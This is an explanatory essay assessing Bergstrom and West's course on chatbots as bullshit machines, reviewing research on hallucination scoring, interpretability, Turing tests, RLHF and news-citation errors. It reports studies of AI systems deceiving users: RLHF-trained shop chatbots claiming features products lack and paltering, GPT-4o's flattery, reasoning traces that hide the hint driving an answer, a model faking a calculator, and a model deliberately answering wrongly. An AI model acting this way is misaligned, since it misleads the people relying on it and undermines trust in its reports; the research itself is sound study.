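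The proof shows less about truth than its title suggests. It builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala which, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, has no notion of truth apart from the documents. A fact is any statement in the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, and a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by assuming that the training text contains no mistakes. Without that assumption, a model fresh from pretraining can be only as truthful as its sources, and Bergstrom and West's claim holds for this stage.

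Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which further training after a model has learned to predict text, including training on human feedback, reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They think progress has stalled because of how developers grade their models. Of the ten widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

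Under right-or-wrong grading, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Answering gives the higher average score even if the chance is only 1 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, but the Nature article gives the correct figure.) A model with a 60 percent chance of being right now averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, by answering, so it does better to abstain. At exactly 75 percent, answering and abstaining both average zero.

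| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 60 percent sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher. If each wrong answer instead takes off one point, the newer model scores −4 and the older one −51.

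Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. They argue, but do not measure, that leaderboards using such grading shape how companies train their models, and OpenAI concedes that the evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The explanation also suits OpenAI, because it spreads the blame across the whole field. Any company can penalize wrong answers in its own training, and with gpt-5-thinking-mini OpenAI accepted a slightly lower headline score in exchange for far fewer errors. "Guess" is therefore a fair description of what pretraining and the usual tests encourage, but whether it describes a particular chatbot depends on how its makers trained it after pretraining.

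### What the model has inside

A model could learn only to imitate text and still carry information about which of its statements are likely to be right. One test of this is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Calibration alone is weak evidence, because if it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, yet the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The evidence also has to show that a model's confidence varies from question to question and that its accuracy varies with it.

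Early results suggested that a system trained to predict text can track the truth. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the comparison, also cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others, which found that people could predict whether a model's answer was right either by asking the model or by reading its internal activity. But those models are several generations old.

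In a newer test, published in the Nature article in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four models from 2025 and tried a safeguard that draws on no outside source. Each model wrote two independent answers to a question, then judged whether they agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the reply became "I don't know". The article reports the percentage of right answers and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong one, so the difference between the two is the percentage of wrong answers.

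| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 began with nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, and the agreement check withheld about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones. If agreement between a model's answers had nothing to do with truth, the check would have withheld GPT-5's wrong and right answers in nearly equal numbers. The pattern was the same for all four models, with about two to four wrong answers withheld for each right one.

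The likely reason is that a model tends to give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, and a different date or name on each attempt if it hasn't. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a technical paper from April 2026, calls such incompatible answers confabulation and treats them as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But a model that has learned a popular myth will also repeat it in both answers and pass the check, and between 9 and 20 percent of the replies in this experiment were still wrong.

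Tests of this kind treat the model as a closed box and judge it by its inputs and outputs, as Bergstrom and West advised readers to do with any algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have tried to study what happens inside the model. The company's announcement of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), acknowledges that its developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

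The researchers studied a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that respond to a recognizable subject such as sport or a particular name. They then graphed how these features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced each word of its answer. To test a graph, they turned a feature up or down and checked whether the answer changed.

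When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologized and did not name a sport. The graphs suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Features that respond to familiar subjects, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them, which allows the model to answer.

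The interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they turned the same features down on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied as if it were unsure. But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. To get interesting effects, the researchers also had to turn the features up or down a lot compared with their activity on the original questions, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

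The researchers also studied a falsehood the model produced without any tampering. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, apparently because the model was trained on plenty of text about him, though it had no reliable record of his papers. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper for him too.

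This mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, not to whether a particular sentence is correct. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the description of a machine that guesses by design, because this model declines by default and needs a further signal to answer. The mechanism also bears on the claim that a false answer is never a malfunction. If one part of a model serves to hold back unsupported answers, and it fails because a name looks familiar, then "malfunction" is a reasonable word for the result. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few prompts to one small model, studied by the company that built it.

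Other cases from the same study are more favorable to Bergstrom and West. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model took the square root of 64 internally, as the working it showed the user implied. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Anthropic's researchers call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. In a third case, the model started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to produce its steps. The same model can therefore work out some answers and make up others, and the two look alike from the outside.

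Bergstrom and West also argue that language models could not lead anyone away from the truth even if they wanted to, because they do not know it. In a November 2025 study at Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues described a model that answered a multiple-choice question correctly when asked plainly, but chose a wrong answer when a sentence before the question suggested that the user meant harm. They investigated whether the right answer was still present inside the model while it gave the wrong one. A program with no information about the right answer could not avoid that answer more often than chance would allow.

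The claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false is therefore wrong as it stands, because models contain usable but uneven information about which of their answers are likely to be right. This does not address Bergstrom and West's remark that a model's words do not refer to things in the world, which is a question for philosophers of language. A chatbot can give fewer wrong dates whether or not that question is settled.

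### What abstention and search can remove

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have had no training after pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and otherwise replies "I don't know". A machine therefore need not make things up, but few people would pay for one this limited. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by other theorists from 2024 and 2025 that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

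Training a model to abstain moves it along this scale by removing answers it would give with low confidence. Abstaining can also remove right answers, and in the table of four models the consistency check withheld between 3 and 13 of them in every hundred questions. Judging when to abstain does not take a large model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in the language can decline the question, while a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence.

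Abstaining when uncertain does not prevent mistakes that a model makes confidently. Some of these mistakes repeat errors in the training text, and others come from how the model represents text. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK, and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model takes in the word as tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out a chain of thought, got the right answer, 1, by going through the word letter by letter.

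Teaching the model more facts is not a simple fix either. In one experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite, further training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and then raised it.

Web search addresses a different cause of error, facts that the training text mentions once or never. A model that can look up a birthday in an obituary doesn't depend on how often its training text mentioned the date. Kalai and colleagues accept that search has reduced hallucinations in a number of studies. They add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that search will not help with a miscount of letters. Search also can't answer a question that no document answers, and if it returns a false document, a model that repeats it accurately will be wrong. In March 2025, Bergstrom and West wrote in the *Changelog* that models with web search suffer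 from the same fabrications and confident false assertions as models without it. They were judging the products of the time, but some such errors will remain as long as the model composes its answer in its own words.

Technical writers sometimes use language that seems to support Bergstrom and West on this point. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), for instance, describes hallucination as an intrinsic reliability problem. "Intrinsic" here means that falsehoods appear in replies to ordinary questions as well as to deliberate attacks, and it doesn't imply that nobody can reduce them. Developers cannot remove the falsehoods from a system that must answer every question, because some questions have no available answer. If the system may decline to answer, they can remove all but the errors it has no evidence against.

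Developers then partly decide how sure a model must be before it answers, and people can check how well they have made that decision. In the February 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told the four models that abstaining would earn a share of a point equal to the threshold, which gives them the same incentive to abstain as a penalty for wrong answers. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale at a threshold of 0.75, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points. Fewer than three in four of the answers they gave were right, so they would have done better to decline every question. They also scored below zero at a threshold of 0.9.

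Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the test is somewhat artificial. The test still gives Bergstrom better evidence against the companies than the fact that their products predict text, because the models had enough information to withhold many of their wrong answers but gave them anyway in their ordinary settings.

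## How chat design and human feedback make the output persuasive

Bergstrom and West blame text prediction only partly. They also argue that companies package the predictor and train it further so that people find its output convincing. If the intention behind a chatbot's bullshit belongs to its developers, as Bergstrom and Ogbunu held, these choices should provide evidence of it.

### The chat window

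People don't think the autocomplete on their phones has opinions. In their first lesson, Bergstrom and West call it a "marketing masterstroke" that AI companies put a more powerful version of autocomplete behind a chat window, where its output looks like messages from a person.

In *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks*, the third lesson, Bergstrom and West use the word "anthropoglossic" for systems designed to mimic human language. They argue that for tens of thousands of years people could safely assume that anything that talks can think, and that people now apply the same rule to programs. This is the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychoanalyst. Its developer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote in 1976 that short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in otherwise normal people". In their guide for instructors, Bergstrom and West add that a program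 that makes pictures is at least as impressive as one that writes, yet nobody is tempted to think of it as conscious.

ELIZA shows that the effect does not depend on marketing, though a company can exploit it. Bergstrom and West hold that companies make it worse through "numerous deliberate choices", but they leave students to work out which design features do so. They also don't show that companies chose the chat window for its effect on customers, since a chat window is also easy to use. For their fourth lesson, on computers that people can talk to, they suggest showing students the 1984 advertisement for the Apple Macintosh and discussing future revolutions in accessible computing. By that comparison, the chat window is a real improvement as well as a sales technique.

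Bergstrom and West now acknowledge in the first lesson that a text predictor could not simulate conversation so well without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot therefore differs from autocomplete in its training as well as its appearance, but they still call the move to a chat window a "small shift".

In the *Journal of Marketing*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to using it. According to the *Changelog* entry that added the study in July 2025, these people are no less concerned about AI's limitations and harms, but they are more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. Tully, Longoni and Appel warn that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, and that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". This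 gives companies a motive to preserve that impression, though the study does not show that any company has acted on it. The study is also only weak evidence about chat interfaces, because it concerns AI in general.

### Passing for human

In their third lesson, Bergstrom and West used to predict that language models might pass the Turing test before any machine like Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. In September 2025 they changed this to say that the models "got there first", because of experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego.

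UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes 2025 experiments in which each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. The judges knew one of the two was a machine, and after five minutes they had to pick the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates and the rest paid online volunteers. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, judges would pick it as the human half the time.

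Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, not statistically different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a particular character. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38. The older GPT-4o was picked 21 percent of the time, slightly less than ELIZA at 23 percent.

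Bergstrom and West limit their concession to five minutes, which is now stricter than the evidence requires. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, and the models still passed. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing did not make five minutes a condition, and that the figure comes from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was whether a judge would be wrong about the machine as often as about a man pretending to be a woman.

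The instructions Jones and Bergen used matter more to the argument about bullshit. Bergstrom and West reprint a slightly modified version for teachers to try in class. It tells the model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who leaves out full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and lacks "expansive world knowledge", so the model has to drop most of what makes a chatbot sound authoritative. Bergen attributes the model's success to human-like mistakes.

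The experiment therefore only indirectly supports the claim that chat design makes language models persuasive. It shows that a model can deceive people about what it is when someone tells it how. But when GPT-4.5 had no character to play, judges identified the real person nearly two times in three. Most people who rely on a chatbot's answers know they are using a machine, so its influence on them must come from something other than passing for human.

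Bergen suspected that the models could appear human but could not work out how to do so on their own. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that their human participants received, and had it write its own instructions. Judges in Finland then sent questions in Finnish to the model and to a person, and compared the two answers side by side. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would spot the machine, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language.

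The judges ended up right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That counted as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, however, the data are also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time.

When the judges went by language, especially slang and colloquial forms, they were wrong more often than right. This fits Bergstrom and West's account of why language models are such good bullshitters, which is that a person knows the jargon and slang of a few groups, while a model has learned those of many. They imagine ChatGPT bluffing at a radiologists' convention, or at least convincing surgeons that it is a radiologist, and conclude that the less people know about a subject, the more credible they will find ChatGPT on it. In an earlier experiment that Segersven and Henttonen cite, a model facing rock climbers had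 the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. That supports the cautious version of the example, in which the surgeons believe ChatGPT but the radiologists may not.

### What training on approval does

Bergstrom and West describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as teaching machines "what humans want to hear from them". They write that the resulting chatbot readily compliments a question but hardly ever tells a user that it has just explained the point. If this is right, training on people's approval should make a model less truthful when the truth is unwelcome.

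Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this. They borrow their categories of bullshit partly from Bergstrom and West's book, but reject Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view that the intention belongs to the designers. They treat the model itself as an agent. Its "effective intent" is whatever outcome its behavior favors, and its "effective belief" is what it internally represents as true. Their Bullshit Index measures how far a model's claims depart from dependence on its beliefs:

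*Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))*

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. A belief is a probability between 0 and 1, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The correlation r is near 1 when the model asserts what it believes and near −1 when it asserts the opposite.

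Suppose a shop's chatbot internally assigns four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of supporting 5G, and tells a customer that the first three do. The standard deviation of the probabilities (σ) is 0.354. Their mean is 0.633 for the three phones the chatbot says support 5G (μ₁) and 0.1 for the other phone (μ₀). The share of phones it says support 5G (q) is 0.75, so √(q(1 − q)) is 0.433. The correlation r is therefore (0.633 − 0.1) ÷ 0.354 × 0.433, or 0.65, and the index is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35. The table gives the index for other sales pitches.

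| Phones the chatbot claims support 5G | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined |

The liar in the fourth row scores as low as the honest chatbot in the first, as Frankfurt's distinction requires, because a liar has to keep track of the truth. The chatbot in the last row answers yes whatever it believes, which makes it a perfect example of indifference. But its index can't be calculated, because it denies no statements that could be compared with the ones it affirms. The index therefore has to be read together with a count of false claims.

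Liang and colleagues made such a count in a simulated shop. The customer could see only prices, while the chatbot also had a list of product features. In different cases, the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention the feature. The researchers tested two small Meta models on these cases before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The figures for Llama-3-8b show how often it claimed the product had the feature.

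| What the chatbot's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). In one case a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the list did not give the screen type for two of the three sets. Before the training, the model replied that the type was not specified. Afterwards it said those two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which suggests OLED without claiming it.

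The researchers also counted four forms of bullshit:

- Empty rhetoric is flowery language without substance. It rose by 39.8 percent in the shop.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and they rose by 26.8 percent.
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It rose by 57.8 percent.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence, and they rose by 55.6 percent.

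After the training, more than 80 percent of the replies earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent. The estimated harm to the buyer from paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, the largest figure of the four.

These results partly support Bergstrom and West, since training for approval made the models' claims less dependent on the truth. But the models still gave sensible probabilities when the researchers asked them multiple-choice questions about the same products. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model does not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". This contradicts Bergstrom and West's second lesson, in which they explain the falsehoods by the models' ignorance of the truth. Ignorance cannot explain why a model that has the right answer available gives the customer a different one.

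The study does not show that every chatbot behaves like this. Its two models were small and already dated, and commercial developers do not train for immediate satisfaction alone. On two other sets of questions, about advice and politics, the four forms rose by only about 4 to 10 percent. The counts are rough, since another language model did the classifying and human raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The false claims about products are better evidence, because the researchers knew what the chatbot's list contained.

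Liang and colleagues also report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These deserve little weight, though they look like almost complete indifference, because the researchers used only cases where the chatbot held unfavorable information. A perfectly honest chatbot would disclose that information every time, so its claims would never vary and it would have no index at all. Many of the cases also cast the chatbot as a seller, for instance of a used car whose engine misfires. When the researchers asked models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26 percent in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Here the intention to persuade came from whoever wrote the instructions, much as Bergstrom and Ogbunu argue.

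The harm also depends on what developers ask raters to judge. The study's web page, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), describes a variant in which raters see a simulation of what happens next, such as the customer discovering the television's real features, before they score the reply. It reports that this drastically reduces the problem. If so, the fault lies in rewarding first impressions, and companies that keep doing so are choosing it over an available alternative.

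OpenAI had made a similar choice in a commercial product. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because trials with users looked good. This episode supports Bergstrom and West better than the simulated shop does, because a leading company put users' approval ahead of a warning from its own testers. The withdrawal counts against their critique, because OpenAI treated the flattery as a fault.

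User complaints are not a dependable safeguard against flattery, though. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, flattering replies left participants more convinced they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. Yet participants rated those replies higher and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that measures quality by such ratings will count flattery as an improvement.

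### Messages about thinking

Many newer chatbots display messages such as "I'm thinking about" or "I'm calculating" while they prepare an answer. In their sixth lesson, *No, They Aren't Doing That*, Bergstrom and West call these messages classic examples of bullshit because they are meant to impress people and do not accurately describe what the program is doing. They make a similar point about the explanations chatbots give when users ask for them. ChatGPT once told them that it had "misremembered" something, but they say that a model does not remember or misremember anything. They argue that a model asked to explain its own mistake can only guess at a plausible reason, like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories.

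This argument contains a claim about accuracy and a claim about purpose. Anthropic's researchers tested the first claim in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39 percent.

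The displayed reasoning usually left out the real cause of the answer, but it was accurate on this point in a quarter or more of the cases. The smaller model in Anthropic's earlier study was similarly mixed, since it accurately described how it found a square root but made up its account of finding a cosine. Bergstrom and West's principle that language models "are not capable of reflecting on and reporting" how they reach their answers is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a weaker rule, that nobody can tell from the text alone whether such a report is accurate.

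Writing out the steps of its reasoning does not make a model's answer more candid. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before replying, most used fewer weasel words but produced more empty rhetoric and paltering. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percent and paltering by 11.5 percent.

The claim about purpose is harder to establish. Bergstrom and West concede that the messages give users something to look at while the machine works, and a progress indicator is useful even if its wording is misleading. A chain of thought also helps to produce the answer, so it is not only for show. And Anthropic, whose findings Bergstrom and West cite as an "admission", published the evidence against its own display, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter conceals his indifference to the truth. But few people who see "I'm thinking about" on a screen will read Anthropic's research. A company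 that knows the description is unreliable and keeps showing it without a warning is open to the charge.

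## How often chatbots are wrong and when the authors would use them

Bergstrom and West's critique depends partly on how often chatbots are wrong, because a confident tone does little harm if the answers are nearly always right. Their evidence on this is mostly examples. In their guide for instructors, they describe asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for leftist critiques of Western civilization. It attributed to Noam Chomsky a sentence calling neoliberalism the root of modern societies' problems, though he never said anything of the kind. They suggest that students ask a chatbot for quotations from famous people and try to find the originals.

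### Wrong answers in search

The ninth lesson, *Blue Links Matter*, is about web search. Google now places an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model, above the list of links. On 27 December 2024, Bergstrom and West asked Google how many US presidents had graduated from the University of Washington. The correct answer is none, but the overview named George Washington, Thomas Jefferson, James Monroe and John Tyler, three of whom died before the university opened.

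In the lesson, Bergstrom and West show the kind of list an ordinary search might have returned, which suggests what went wrong. One page on it mentions four presidents with degrees from "this college" and names the same four men. Another lists Jefferson, Monroe and Tyler as students of William & Mary. If Gemini was working from pages like these, it attached a statement about one college to another rather than inventing the names. A system can make that mistake even when it has good documents.

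Bergstrom and West ran two other tests in January 2025. They asked ChatGPT three times in a row who wrote "A National Prayer for Peace", and it named an Anglican dean, then Maya Angelou, then a Messianic pastor. They also repeatedly asked Google whether Ed Sheeran has a song called "The Crow". Google's AI overview answered yes each time they put the title in quotation marks and no each time they left the marks out.

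The song is the more troubling case for a careful user. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that withholds an answer when two attempts disagree. It would probably have caught the error about the prayer, but it would have missed the one about the song because the same wording always produced the same wrong answer. Bergstrom and West use the song to argue against people who blame bad answers on bad questions, since nobody could know in advance to leave out the quotation marks.

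These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often, because Bergstrom and West picked them. Google claims that errors in its overviews are hard to find. Bergstrom and West reply that they find them easily, and they invite classes to try. But a single try can mislead in either direction. Willison, a software developer, points to an example from Mike Caulfield, who is known for the SIFT method of checking online claims. Google's AI Mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally got it wrong, so one screenshot could show either a success or a failure. Measuring the error rate takes many questions, chosen before anyone has seen the answers.

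### The test behind 37 and 94 percent

Bergstrom and West added measured citation error rates to the lesson in March 2025. They write that commercial language models cite incorrect or non-existent sources at rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok. The numbers come from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in the Columbia Journalism Review.

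In February 2025, Tow Center researchers tested eight search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a beta version of Grok 3. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and link. Together the tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3 answered 94 percent of its queries incorrectly.

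This task is narrower than the sentence in the course suggests. The researchers asked the tools to trace a passage to its origin, rather than asking ordinary questions and checking the references in the replies. They acknowledge that people may not typically use chatbots this way. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results. The test supports Bergstrom and West's view that a list of links does this job better, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot gives a false reference when someone asks it to explain, say, a tax rule.

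The scores also combine two failings, searching badly and not admitting that a search has failed. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the researchers expected a tool to decline in those cases. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools, Grok 3 and Perplexity Pro, gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they were more likely to give a definite answer. The charge that chatbots cite sources that don't exist fits Grok 3 best, since 154 of its citations led to error pages.

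### Whether error rates have fallen

Broadcasters have tested chatbots in a way that is closer to everyday use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade answers to questions about the news. In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants 30 common questions, drawn from real audience questions, and graded 2,709 replies. In the accompanying toolkit, the BBC/EBU team define a "significant issue" as one that could materially mislead the user.

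| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45 percent may include true answers, because a reply could be marked down for giving no source or for a link that did not support its claim. Twenty percent of replies had significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, and 14 percent lacked important context.

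The rate varied greatly with the question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and in 47 percent of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The figure was 18 percent for whether Türkiye is in the European Union, and 9 percent even for a fact as simple and settled as the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU concludes that assistants struggle most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and topics that mix fact with opinion.

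The graders had a stake in the results, because broadcasters worry that assistants draw readers away, and the same report asks for more control over how AI companies use broadcasters' material. Each question also began with a request to use that broadcaster's own sources. Few members of the public would add this, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. These points weaken the sourcing figures more than the accuracy figure.

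The BBC's own results give some evidence of improvement over time. In the round it published in February 2025, 51 percent of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37 percent in the later round, though the broadcasters had updated the method in between. The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round to 0.5 percent, or 17 of 3,113, in the international one.

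On SimpleQA, the newer of OpenAI's two small models gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than the older one, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. Users benefit whether a model replaces wrong answers with correct ones or with refusals, but after a refusal they still have to find the answer themselves.

Error rates have fallen on both of these tasks, but the evidence on citations is less encouraging. In a November 2024 study of ChatGPT alone, the Tow Center found confident misattributions, and it found the same kind of errors in February.

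All these numbers describe products from 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced many of the models since, so 45 and 94 percent may not be accurate error rates for chatbots in late 2026. The differences between kinds of question are more likely to last than the averages, because a death toll that changes daily will be harder to report than the number of World Cup hosts, whatever the model.

### What they find chatbots good for

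Bergstrom and West like much about the technology, though summaries of their critique often omit this. In the fourth lesson, *Computers You Can Talk to*, they compare it to the Apple Macintosh, which brought the mouse and the graphical interface to a mass market in 1984. Before then, people had to learn the computer's commands. The Macintosh reduced how much they had to learn, and language models could go further by letting people give instructions in ordinary language.

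One of the two authors recalls that in 1979, when he was eight, a friend borrowed a Commodore PET computer for the weekend and asked him what game they should write. He wanted Space Invaders with aliens that don't shoot back, and didn't understand why they couldn't just tell the computer that. In January 2025 he typed the request into ChatGPT, which wrote the program in Python. The lesson's principle is that language models make computing "radically more accessible" to untrained users.

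Other approved uses depend on what a text predictor does well. A model trained on huge amounts of writing is good at knowing what people usually say, which helps with speech recognition and with devices for people who cannot speak. Bergstrom and West recall a 2012 lecture at which Stephen Hawking took several minutes to compose each two-sentence answer, and they think a modern predictive model would have made him much faster. They also ask chatbots for words they have forgotten. ChatGPT told them that the correct term for true randomness was "aleatory" rather than "aleatoric" uncertainty. (Here the chatbot served them less well than they suppose, since both forms are common and machine-learning researchers generally write "aleatoric".)

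They recommend a similar method for search. When they half remembered a family of averages from college, ChatGPT gave them the name, "power mean", and they then found a reliable explanation online.

Their warmest praise came in April 2025, two months after the launch. Prompted by one of Willison's blog posts, they gave OpenAI's o3 model photographs without location data, and it identified a spot beneath the Pulaski Bridge in Queens and a third-floor hotel room in Manchester, New Hampshire. In a round of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street picture was taken, the authors guessed within five miles of the correct spot in Athens and o3 guessed within two. They call this "uncannily good" and also frightening, because stalkers and authoritarian governments could use it. They don't say how many times it missed, so these successes are selected examples, like the failures in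 search.

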